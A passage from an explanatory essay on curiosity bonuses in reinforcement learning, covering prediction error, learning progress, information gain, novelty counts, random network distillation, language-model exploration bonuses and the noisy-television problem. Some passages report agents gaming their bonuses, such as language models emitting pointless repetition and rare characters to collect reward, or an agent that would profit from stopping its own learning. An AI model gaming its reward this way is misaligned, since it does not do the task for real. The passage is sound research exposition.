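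The robot also chose its actions differently from Pathak's agent. It listed the actions open to it, estimated how much learning progress each would bring, and took the one with the highest estimate. For simplicity, the researchers had it consider only the next step. An estimate of progress therefore guided each choice, whereas Pathak's policy may not have represented surprise at all. This makes the robot a better candidate for wanting to learn, at least on theories that locate desire in expected reward.

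Schmidhuber later restated progress in terms of data compression. A regularity allows an observer to store its history in fewer bits, as the law of gravity does for records of falling apples. The bonus is the number of bits saved by an improvement in the model:

i = L(history, old model) − L(history, new model)

Here L is the length of the shortest description of the history that can be written using the model, including the description of the model itself. Since both models are tested on the same history, an agent earns nothing just by moving from a leaf to a wall. But testing each new model on a lifetime of data takes far too long, so working systems have had to rely on approximations. Pathak and colleagues went back to prediction error in 2017 because, they said, they knew of no feasible way to measure progress.

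Schmidhuber gives an example to show that an agent can pursue learning progress in places it has never been. Every red box in some environment contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open unopened red boxes. It can expect to learn the pattern inside each one without yet knowing what the pattern is.

Schmidhuber also applies the theory to people. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he recalls learning to juggle three balls after the age of 25 and noticing an idiotic grin in the mirror whenever he improved. He extends the theory to art, science, music and jokes, mostly based on examples like this one. He also proposes an experiment in which people would learn to predict hidden sequences while rating how rewarding they found it. The theory implies that the reported reward should peak when predictions are improving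 fastest and disappear once the predictions are perfect.

### Information gain

An agent can also keep track of how its beliefs change. Suppose that θ stands for a complete hypothesis about how the world works, and that the agent gives each hypothesis a probability. After an observation it revises these probabilities, and the bonus is the distance between the new ones and the old ones:

i(t) = Σ p_new(θ)·log₂[p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)]

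The sum is taken over all the hypotheses, measured in bits, and called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged and positive otherwise. Before acting, the agent doesn't know what it will observe, so it can only aim for the action with the highest expected gain.

Information gain cannot be calculated exactly for a large neural network. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) approximated it in *VIME*, one of the early uses of information gain in deep reinforcement learning. Their network gives each connection a mean and a spread instead of a single strength, so it represents a range of hypotheses. The bonus measures how far learning from the latest observation shifts these means and spreads. When the researchers gave a network data unlike anything in its training, this measure rose sharply, then fell as the network learned to fit the new data.

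Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated machines that earned reward only for success, such as a car escaping from a valley or a robot cheetah running a certain distance. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded, and agents with a prediction-error bonus also did badly. VIME agents reached the goal in most cases. Pathak and colleagues later reported the opposite ranking in their maze, where VIME scored 46% on average and their own prediction-error bonus scored 100%. But the two agents also used different learning algorithms, so neither result shows which bonus is better in general.

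Information gain is closely related to compression progress. Houthooft and colleagues show that if an agent revises its beliefs perfectly, the two formulas differ only in whether they measure the distance from the old beliefs to the new or the reverse. The choice of direction made no significant difference in their experiments. The difference between the formulas matters more for agents that learn imperfectly, as all the agents described here do.

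Since these early experiments, researchers have added rewards for acquiring a range of distinct skills and have computed bonuses from more elaborate world models. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews this work and emphasizes that each bonus can fail to sustain exploration in characteristic ways. Belikov suggests that some bonuses may make up for one another's weaknesses, and proposes experiments in which limited energy would stop an agent from settling permanently into one pattern of behaviour.

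### Watching a lamp

A small example shows how the bonuses differ. A lamp flashes red, blue, red, blue endlessly. An agent has seen one red flash and watches the next ones. Its world model contains only two hypotheses, that the colours alternate and that a coin toss decides each one. Alternation starts with a probability of 10%.

Before its first look, the agent therefore gives blue a probability of 55%, which is the 10% for alternation plus half of the remaining 90%. One standard measure of prediction error is surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. The squared error in the earlier formulas is a special case, up to constants. When blue appears, the surprisal is 0.86 bits. The agent then revises its beliefs, and the probability of alternation rises from 10% to 18%. Under the new beliefs, the same flash would have had a probability of 59% and a surprisal of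 0.76 bits. The agent's learning progress is the drop in surprisal, 0.10 bits. Its information gain, which measures the change in its beliefs, is 0.04 bits.

| Look | Belief in alternation beforehand | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 47% | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
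| 5 | 64% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 88% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The bonus for prediction error is highest at the first look, when the agent understands the lamp least, and falls from then on. The bonuses for learning progress and information gain start low, because the agent is fairly sure that the lamp is random and a single flash does little to change that belief. They peak around the third and fourth looks, when the agent is beginning to recognize the pattern, and then fade.

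If the lamp breaks the pattern at the eighth look, the agent's prediction error is 4.9 bits, because it was 93% sure of alternation and gave the wrong colour a probability of only about 3%. Ruling out alternation gives it an information gain of 3.9 bits. Its learning progress depends on the measure. By Schmidhuber's comparison, its error has fallen by 3.9 bits, because it would now give the same flash a probability of 50%. By the method of Oudeyer and colleagues, the reward is negative, because average error has gone up. From then on the agent believes that the lamp is random, so each further flash brings 1 bit of prediction error and no information gain.

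### Being wrong, becoming less wrong, changing one's mind

The first formula rewards prediction error. Errors usually lead to learning, but learning reduces the reward. If an engineer stopped the world model from learning, the agent could collect the full 0.86 bits every time it looked at the lamp. Someone who wanted to understand the lamp would consider being unable to learn about it a serious setback. If an agent with this bonus could stop its own world model from learning, doing so would increase its reward.

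Learning progress rewards an agent for reducing its prediction error, so an agent whose world model had stopped learning would earn nothing. The total reward is also limited. Over the seven looks in the table, progress adds up to the fall in error, about 0.8 bits, and further watching could never bring it above 0.86. An agent might get around this limit by forgetting the pattern and learning it again. Schmidhuber's comparison would reward the relearning each time, because it measures only what happens when the model learns from an event. Oudeyer and colleagues' measure subtracts reward when errors rise, so the agent would lose about as much by forgetting as it gained by relearning. Their measure is closer than Schmidhuber's to what a person who wanted to understand something would care about, even though it punished the agent for discovering that its favourite theory was false.

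Information gain rewards an agent for changing its beliefs, whether or not they become more accurate. Suppose a coin toss had been choosing the colours all along. Seven flashes would still fit the alternating pattern about once in 128 tries, and the agent would then be 93% sure of something false, having received exactly the rewards in the table, including those for learning progress. Knowledge has to be true, but none of these formulas includes a test for truth, because each uses only the agent's own predictions and observations. People also can't compare their beliefs with the world except by making more observations. But a person who learned that the pattern had been a fluke would usually think she had failed to get what she wanted, whereas an agent's past rewards stay the same whatever it discovers later.

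## Rewards for novelty

The bonuses described so far depend on what an agent predicts or believes. Novelty bonuses depend on what it has already encountered, and are highest in states it has rarely or never visited, even if it could have predicted exactly what it would find there.

### New things and unexpected things

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) call something novel if it matches nothing in memory, and surprising if it conflicts with a prediction. When a car's odometer first reaches 100,000, the number is novel because the driver has never seen it there, but it isn't surprising to anyone who saw 99,999 a minute earlier. In an example from the paper, a driver clicks the unlock button on the key and then finds the car door locked. Locked car doors are familiar, but this one is surprising because the driver expected it to open.

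Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise often, and perhaps always, accompanies novelty. If an animal is always predicting something, it must have been expecting something else whenever a completely new thing turns up. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne called a thing relatively novel if it combines familiar features in a new way, and absolutely novel if some of the features are new. Nobody can picture a feature unlike any they have met. But an odometer reading of 100,000 is only relatively novel. A driver can picture it in advance because the digits are familiar, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

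They also object to the common practice in machine learning of treating improbable things as novel. A man who once found a bear in his kitchen has good reason to think it unlikely to happen again, but a second bear would not be novel to him, because he would remember the first.

The distinction between novelty and surprise seems to matter in people. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an experiment in which volunteers made long sequences of choices. In the model the researchers fitted to their behaviour, novelty led people to explore, while surprise adjusted how quickly they learned.

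### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus counts how often the agent has been in a state s. If N(s) is the number of visits, including the present one, the weighted bonus is

β·i(t) = β/√N(s)

The agent receives β on its first visit to a state, β/2 on its fourth and β/10 on its hundredth. A hundred visits to one state earn it about 18.6β in total, whereas one visit each to a hundred new states earns 100β.

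The square root comes from statistics. If an agent estimates an action's average reward from several tries, the typical error after four tries is half what it was after one. Adding a bonus proportional to this error makes the agent treat each little-tried option as if it were about as good as the evidence allows, a policy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent benefits if the option is good, and if it is bad, a few more tries reveal this and the bonus shrinks. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites a theorem that, for repeated choices between slot machines, the total loss from bad choices grows only logarithmically with time under a bonus of this kind. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a similar guarantee for agents that move between states. They add that a bonus proportional to 1/N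 cannot provide it, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

Counting works only if states repeat. In Montezuma's Revenge, the picture changes whenever a skull rolls slightly further along the floor, so the agent almost never sees the same screen twice. Nearly every screen therefore has a count of zero when the agent first sees it, and the agent can collect close to the full bonus by standing still while the skull rolls. To be useful, a count has to include visits to similar states, which requires a way to decide which states are similar.

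### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues let a density model decide. This is a program that learns how common different pictures are in the agent's experience and assigns each picture a probability. Let ρ be the probability of a picture before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, and had seen this picture N times among n pictures, then

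ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The model does not really count, but one can still solve the two equations for N. The solution is the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives each of two pictures a probability of 1%. Seeing each picture once more raises the first probability to 2% but the second to only 1.01%. The first picture's pseudo-count is about 1 and the second's is about 99, because the model was still learning about the first and had little left to learn about the second. This partly answers the objection about improbable things, because two equally improbable pictures can differ in novelty. But the bear would still have a count of only one, however well the man remembered it.

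Their experiments used a simple density model that worked at the level of pixels. They tested it on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, by making the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk for 250,000, and then do both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing. On average it grew in proportion to the real number of crossings, although the cars were in different positions each time. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the scenes of waiting and of reaching the far side looked partly alike. An agent with this bonus would therefore receive a slightly smaller reward for crossing the road after a long wait.

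The theory behind the method also requires the density model's learning to slow down over time, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a follow-up that used neural networks. If the model kept adjusting at a constant rate, the pseudo-count could not grow past a fixed limit, and no picture could ever become thoroughly familiar.

Pseudo-counts are closely related to the rewards for learning in the previous section. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a suitable model, the information gained from a picture is never more than 1/N̂, so the model has little left to learn from a picture with a high pseudo-count. The two approaches differ in what the model learns. A density model learns how often each picture occurs, but not the order in which pictures appear. An agent could therefore see every room often enough to exhaust the bonus and still not learn which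 door leads where.

### Copying a random network

The Montezuma's Revenge player that Burda and colleagues built in 2018 uses a different method, random network distillation. One neural network, the target, has random connections that never change. It turns each picture x into a list of numbers, f(x), which have no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, trains on the pictures the agent sees and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its error:

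i(t) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is low on pictures like those it has trained on and high on others, so it measures unfamiliarity. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, then tested it on new examples of that digit. Its error was smaller when it had trained on more examples of the digit. The test also showed that ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible picture, which would have removed the bonus even for places the agent had never been.

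The bonus is the predictor's error in matching the output of an arbitrary network for the picture already on the screen, rather than in forecasting the next one. The right answer for a given picture is always the same, so chance events in the game don't make the task harder. Endlessly changing pictures can still trap an agent that seeks novelty. The method also shows that novelty and knowledge are different goals, because the predictor learns only to imitate the arbitrary network, which is of no interest to someone trying to understand the game's pyramid.

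A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse.

### Scores in Montezuma's Revenge

With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Across 60 Atari games, adding the bonus to a standard agent reduced the number of games in which it failed to do much better than random play from 15 to 10. Two years later, Burda and colleagues used far more experience, nearly 2 billion frames in most of their experiments, and reported these average scores for Montezuma's Revenge:

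| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| Agent without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Previous best, using pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |

One of their longer runs visited all 24 rooms. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, has since beaten these scores, averaging more than 43,000 points. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one by reloading a saved game, and explores from there.

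Random network distillation did not help in every game. In Pitfall!, where the average human scores 6,464, the agent found no points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the main obstacle to finishing the first level was having to save two keys for the last two doors. Opening nearer doors brings an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it.

Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it also began to jump back and forth over a moving skull or step in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach safely. A player who wanted to see new places would have no reason to do this in a room she knew well, so the agent, if it is seeking anything, seems to be seeking unusual screens.

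### When novelty is a good guide

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six bonuses in small simulated worlds, most of them with 100 states arranged in rooms and corridors. All the agents planned using a learned model and had perfect memories, so differences in performance came from the bonus. The novelty bonus for a state was −log of its share of past visits. The researchers measured how quickly each agent found every state, how accurately it learned where its actions led, and how evenly it spread its visits.

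Agents rewarded for novelty spread their visits most evenly, while agents rewarded for information gain usually did best on the other two measures. The results depended heavily on the world's layout. Some worlds had a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave. Novelty rewards worked better there, because agents seeking information try every action and so keep ending up in that room. In worlds that branched heavily, the novelty seekers went from among the best to among the worst at finding new states, because they headed for rarely visited states they already knew how to reach and left other actions untried.

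Because novelty seekers spread their visits evenly, they were the soonest to find a reward that the researchers added late without revealing its location. When the researchers revealed the location, agents that had sought information reached the reward fastest because they had the better map. An agent with an equal mix of the two bonuses performed close to the best on all the original measures across 135 types of world.

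These results complicate the evidence that novelty drives human exploration. Gruaz and colleagues point out that the experiment with this finding had a layout much like their unbranched worlds, where novelty works well, and they suggest repeating it with a branching layout. They also caution that people in complicated surroundings seem to rely mostly on habit-like, model-free learning, whereas the simulated agents plan.

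Some recent bonuses no longer reward novelty in the strict sense. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train two networks to describe the agent's situation in such a way that each state and action lies close to the states that tend to follow it. The bonus is the distance

i(t) = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

where φ(s, a) describes the present state and action, and ψ(s_f) describes a state the agent reached later in the same run. It is large when the present gives little clue to where the agent will end up. By their analysis, it favours states that lead to a wide range of futures, provided the agent has been to those futures before, so a place it has never seen does not earn the most.

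In simulated mazes, robots with this bonus covered more ground than robots with random network distillation or Pathak's prediction-error bonus. A humanoid robot learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall. Mohamed and colleagues think one reason may be that their bonus does not fade to zero as the agent covers the available space. A rival method, which compares each state with a memory of the current episode, did better on a robot-arm task.

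### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used similar bonuses in training language models. Usually, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer, which tends to make its attempts more alike. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that as a model settled on the right answers to problems it could solve, it also produced fewer different answers to problems it had never solved.

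Counting runs into the same difficulty as in Atari games, because two long pieces of reasoning are almost never identical. Song and colleagues avoid it by counting only final answers. Even over a large number of attempts, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a problem on average. The bonus for giving answer a to problem x is

i = min{1, 1/√N(x, a)}

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer before. The researchers exclude the answer itself from the part of the text that the bonus can change, which stops the model from earning the bonus by attaching odd answers to its usual reasoning.

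With this bonus, the models solved more of the training problems, but their results on new problems did not consistently improve. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus made the models repeat wrong answers too often. They then subtracted 0.5 from the bonus, making it positive for an answer given fewer than four times, zero at four and negative after that. This version beat ordinary training on nearly every measure of performance on new problems. But as they note, subtracting a constant does not change, on average, the direction in which training pushes the model. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the model has acquired a new preference, such as a distaste for repeated answers.

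In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a method based on coin flips to estimate how often the model has produced similar reasoning. Each time a stretch of text occurs, the program labels it with 20 fresh random numbers, each either 1 or −1. A network is trained to predict the labels, but because they are random, it can do no better than output their average. For text that has occurred once, the average is a row of 1s and −1s, and the mean of their squares is 1. For text that has occurred 100 times, the positive and negative labels largely cancel, and the mean square is about 1/100. After N occurrences the mean square is about 1/N, so its inverse is an estimate of the count. Because the network works on the model's internal representation of the text, it can treat differently worded passages as similar.

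Zhang and colleagues found that they had to restrict the bonus. They discard isolated spikes and remove the reward for meaningless repetition, pointless code and rare characters that the model produces only because they earn the bonus. A count cannot distinguish these characters from a new line of argument, since both are new. They also cap the bonus so that an unusual wrong answer still counts as wrong.

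The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition, the model was right in 11.2% of attempts after training with a standard method called GRPO, and in 13.4% with the bonus added. The bonus also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 50% to 60%, or three more of the 30 problems. The untrained model had solved 53.3%, so standard training alone had slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve, and the bonus more than restored it. Across six mathematics tests, the bonus raised accuracy by an average of about two percentage points. In a separate experiment on writing database queries, it raised accuracy on an unfamiliar set of databases from 74.7% to 78.0%.

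Other researchers have abandoned explicit counts. *CDE* (2025) reports that numerical summaries of sentences did not separate different patterns of reasoning well enough to count them, and bases its bonus on signals from the policy and the value function instead. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures diversity from the model's internal states, without training an extra network.

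### Wanting the new, or tiring of the old

Two diners might each avoid ordering the same dish twice in a week for different reasons. One wants variety, so she chooses dishes she hasn't had lately. The other likes particular dishes but tires of each one she eats. Their orders may match for months. If the restaurant then adds a dish neither has tasted, the first diner has a reason to order it because it is new, while the second has no liking for it yet.

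A count bonus can produce either pattern, depending on the rest of the agent. In a model-free agent, the learned value of a room gradually falls as its bonus shrinks. Such an agent is much like the second diner, except that it can extend its liking for old doorways to a new one. Gruaz and colleagues' agents are more like the first diner, because they calculate each state's bonus from the number of visits and plan a route accordingly. If an experimenter secretly reset the count for a familiar room to zero, such a planner would set off for it at the next opportunity. A model-free agent would have to enter the room by chance and receive the bonus before its preference changed. The planner's attraction to each room follows from a general rule about rarely visited places, so the planner has the better claim to a standing desire for novelty. But its designers gave it a fixed set of states. It can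 seek a state in that set that it has never entered, but not one outside the set, so it cannot seek absolute novelty in Berlyne's sense.

Rats show a similar pattern. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes experiments in which rats were put back at a fork in a maze and strongly preferred the branch they had not just explored. This preference largely disappeared when both branches quickly led to the same place, so the rats were seeking a change of place, not just a different turn. This looks like a general preference for places not recently seen, although a rule of avoiding the last place visited would produce the same choices. Nagel argues that curious animals want to gain knowledge, and that surprise is the signal that rewards them for gaining it. On a view like hers, it would be a mistake to equate what an animal wants with whatever triggers its reward.

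Another possibility, based on the statistical case for count bonuses, is that the agent wants new states only as a means to undiscovered task reward. But an agent with this derived desire would lose interest in a state once it knew the state held no reward. In Song and colleagues' mathematics problems, marking an answer once settles whether it is right, so repeating a wrong answer reveals nothing more. The original bonus still rewarded repeated wrong answers, at half the full rate after four tries and a tenth after a hundred.

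## What the noisy television shows about the object of curiosity

An agent given bonuses for prediction error or novelty can be kept in one place indefinitely by a source of endless random pictures. Researchers call this the noisy television problem and usually treat it as an engineering fault, but it is also some of the best evidence about what such an agent could be said to want.

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned one point for reaching it. Agents that learned from the point alone never found the goal, while agents with an added bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did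 learn to reach the goal reliably after enough training.

The television slowed both agents that used Pathak's features and agents that used random ones. Pathak's features can ignore a television that is always on, just as they ignore leaves in the wind, but this agent could change the channel. When it does, the new picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so the features have to record something about the screen, even though what appears there is unpredictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) lists this as a known weakness of Pathak's method. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) call the always-on kind "state noise" and the kind that the agent sets off "action-triggered noise".

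### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent's uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic, if more data would remove it, and irreducible, or aleatoric, if it comes from randomness that would remain however much data the agent had. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar coin has both kinds. She doesn't know whether the coin is biased, but she could find out by tossing it many times. She also doesn't know how the next toss will land, and she couldn't learn that from any number of earlier tosses.

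Whether a prediction error can be learned away depends partly on the learner. Simulated static usually comes from a random-number generator, which is a fixed calculation, so anyone who worked out the calculation and its starting value could predict every pixel. None of the agents described here could do that. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a world model that is too simple or a hidden part of the environment can trap an agent just as true randomness does. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) likewise counts an error as irreducible for practical purposes if the agent's world model cannot learn it away.

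### A random pixel and a random screen

Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black or white each time the agent looks at it. Even a perfect world model gives each colour a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit, every time, and further learning cannot lower it.

Information gain behaves differently. Suppose the agent doesn't know the pixel's bias and starts by treating every value of θ, the probability of white, as equally likely. If the first look shows white, high values of θ become more likely and low values less likely, and the gain is

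∫₀¹ 2θ·log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

A first look that shows black gives the agent the same amount of information. After ten looks, half of them white, the agent can expect about 0.06 bits from the next one, and after a hundred looks, again half white, about 0.007 bits. Over the first hundred looks it gains roughly 3 bits of information about the bias, while its prediction errors add up to about 100 bits.

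A bonus for novelty depends on what the agent counts as the same state. A screen of 100 such pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so in a million looks the chance that any picture appears twice is less than one in a billion billion. An agent that counts exact pictures therefore treats every one as new and gets the full bonus each time. A pseudo-count can reduce this problem. Suppose the density model learns how often each pixel is white and treats the pixels as independent. One more picture of static then barely changes its probabilities. After 10,000 looks, the pseudo-count formula would give a picture the agent has never seen a count of about 100, and the bonus would fall to a tenth of its full value.

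### Candidates for the desire

People sometimes persist with something pointless because they have misjudged it. A woman who believes that static hides a coded message may study it for hours, but she will stop once she is convinced there is no message. An agent that stays at a noisy television has not misjudged it in this way, because its value function predicts a steady bonus and the bonus arrives. More experience makes that prediction more accurate and does not weaken the agent's reason to stay. (The agents that eventually left the television in the maze could also earn a point at the goal.) So if the agent desires whatever its bonus rewards, it must desire something that a television can supply.

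Learning is therefore a poor candidate for the object of the agent's curiosity. Bhaskara and Wang ran a particularly clear test in a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed a picture made of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always showed the same picture, so an agent could learn it. In the right half, every pixel was set to black or white at random, with equal odds, at each visit. There were no walls, and the agent started at the border. An agent with a bonus for prediction error stopped visiting the left half within a few thousand steps. At the end of training, its world model had an average error of 7.11 on the left half's pictures. A model that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have had an error of 7.07. An agent that wanted to learn could have stayed with the 450 learnable pictures, but this one left them for pictures from which it could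 learn nothing.

Knowledge is harder to rule out, because each look at the screen shows the agent which pixels are white, and it couldn't have known that beforehand. A person who wanted to know how every coin in a long series landed would also have to keep watching. The television therefore counts against a desire to know how the world works, but less clearly against a desire to find out particular facts. However, knowing a fact involves retaining it, at least briefly, and the bonus would be the same if the agent lost each picture as soon as the program had computed the error.

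The bonus rewards prediction error in every case, even when an engineer stops the world model from learning, so error is one candidate for what the agent wants. But error would be a strange thing to want, and the fact that the formula rewards it does not show that the agent represents it. A model-free policy may have come to value the television, or the button that changes the channel, without representing error at all. An agent that keeps watching the television therefore gives us much better evidence about what it does not want than about what it wants.

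### Is static surprising?

Surprise is a more natural object of curiosity than error, and Nagel describes curiosity as "a kind of appetite for surprise". She denies that static is surprising, because we have no particular expectations about how its pixels will be arranged. But static is highly surprising by the standard measure, surprisal. A screen of 100 random black-and-white pixels carries 100 bits at every look, whereas an event with a one-in-a-hundred chance carries only 6.6.

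One way to reconcile them is to compare the surprisal of an event with the amount the observer expected. Someone who knows that a screen is random expects 100 bits and gets 100, so the excess is zero. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance expects less than 0.1 bits on average, so if the event happens, its 6.6 bits are far more than expected.

But this doesn't capture surprise either. Suppose the static suddenly formed a human face. If the pixels really are random, that picture is as probable as any other, so its surprisal is again 100 bits, with no excess. A viewer would still be astonished, probably because she had given some small probability to another hypothesis, such as that somebody was transmitting pictures, and the face makes her nearly certain of it. If that probability was one in a million, her information gain is about 20 bits. Ordinary surprise seems closer to a change of belief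 than to improbability, which supports Nagel's view of static. If so, an agent with a bonus for prediction error is not seeking surprise in this sense, while an agent with a bonus for information gain comes closer to it.

This causes a difficulty for Nagel's account of how animals avoid such traps. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, suggests that learning from reward teaches an animal to pass up small, short-term surprises such as coin flips for larger ones later. She accepts that artificial agents can get stuck flipping coins or changing channels, and calls the results of these actions "mildly surprising". But if static is unsurprising because we expect nothing definite of it, the same should be true of a coin, which is in effect a screen with one pixel.

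Nagel's suggestion works if coin flips eventually score close to zero, as they do for information gain, but not if they keep their full surprisal. If they do keep it, at 1 bit a flip and a discount factor of 0.99, flipping forever is worth 100 bits. The alternating lamp described earlier yields only about 3.3 bits of surprisal, however long the agent watches, because it becomes predictable. An agent that looked further ahead would then be more firmly attached to the coin. Nagel mentions as other possible protections that most animals have no easy way to produce random events, and that some artificial agents use a learned model of their own prediction failures to plan longer explorations. She also concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels.

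### The comparison with thirst

Nagel has another way to defend the view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, even if its reward signal misfires. Thirst relies on forebrain neurons that respond to ion concentration. Its function is to maintain the fluid balance of the whole body, not a particular concentration in the forebrain, and in some diseases the concentration there does not reflect the body's balance. Similarly, surprise normally marks a gain in knowledge, though an illusion can surprise an animal and leave it with a false belief. On this view, an agent in front of a television still desires knowledge but has a faulty signal, like a patient who is thirsty after drinking plenty.

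Something similar could be true of an artificial agent. Designers reward prediction error because errors usually lead to learning. On a theory like Tan's, which ties what a state represents to its function, the bonus might therefore represent an opportunity to learn and misrepresent television static as one.

The comparison with thirst, however, involves three things: the signal, what the animal seeks, and the benefit it gets. A thirsty rat responds to ions, seeks water and benefits from a better fluid balance. It is more natural to say that the rat wants water than that it wants fluid balance. If curiosity has the same structure, the animal may want to look, sniff and handle, and knowledge may be the benefit. Nagel could answer that water is an obvious object for thirst, whereas curious animals explore bedding, mazes and plastic toys, which have little in common except that the animal learns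 something about them. That argument is reasonable for rats, but much weaker for an agent that leaves a room full of learnable pictures to watch static.

A patient with a thirst disorder can also learn from a doctor that she has had enough water, and treat her thirst as a false alarm. She can do this because she has other information about her body. An agent that has only its prediction error cannot check that signal against anything else.

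### Bonuses that discount noise

Recent remedies provide a kind of check. Hou and colleagues reward learning progress, measured with a second network. At regular intervals the world model trains on new data, and the second network learns to predict how large the errors were before that training. The bonus is

i(t) = g(t) − ε(t)

where ε(t) is the logarithm of the world model's present squared error and g(t) is the second network's estimate of what it would have been before the update. Static is as unpredictable after training as before, so the two terms cancel on average. The researchers use an estimated average because comparing two errors directly can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

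Hou and colleagues first tested the bonus on pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. An earlier method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two kinds of picture different bonuses until then. They then tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise, one had a flickering wall, and one showed a random photograph whenever the agent stood idle. Their agents visited 1,348 places on average across the three versions, about 95 more than the next best method. The photographs hurt the rival methods more than the flickering wall did.

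In a task with a simulated car, Hou and colleagues added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The agent with Pathak's features explored 91% of the possible positions and speeds without the noise, but only 13% with it. The agent with the learning-progress bonus was much less affected, dropping from 77% to 67%, but it explored less than the other agent without the noise.

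Bhaskara and Wang subtract a different quantity, the error that remains after the world model has trained on an observation. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this error, and the bonus is the present error minus the critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the bonus there stays high and the agent keeps returning. Each return gives the critic another example, until it corrects its estimate and the agent moves on. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict, not the picture itself. By step 400 of 35,000, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value.

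These were the average errors on the learnable half of the grid after training, over five runs:

| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
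| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

Four of the bonuses did worse than moving at random, including learning progress measured one observation at a time, which is a very noisy estimate. Random network distillation appears twice because its result depends on whether novelty is measured by picture or by position. By picture, the random half always counted as new, but by position, a cell there counted as familiar after a few visits. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested this agent only in this grid.

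The critic also changes what the agent could be said to want. If an engineer stopped the world model from learning, its errors would be as large after training as before, the critic would learn to predict them, and the bonus would shrink to zero. An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus would keep receiving its bonus. The agent with the critic is rewarded for being ignorant of something it could learn, which matches curiosity much better, although the reward comes before any learning.

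An agent can also resist noise because it is looking for something else. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives no reward, only a description of one goal state. The agent learns a representation of each place and heads for places whose representations resemble the goal's. At first, almost all of them do. When the agent passes through a place without finding the goal, that place's representation becomes less like the goal's, so the agent tries other places.

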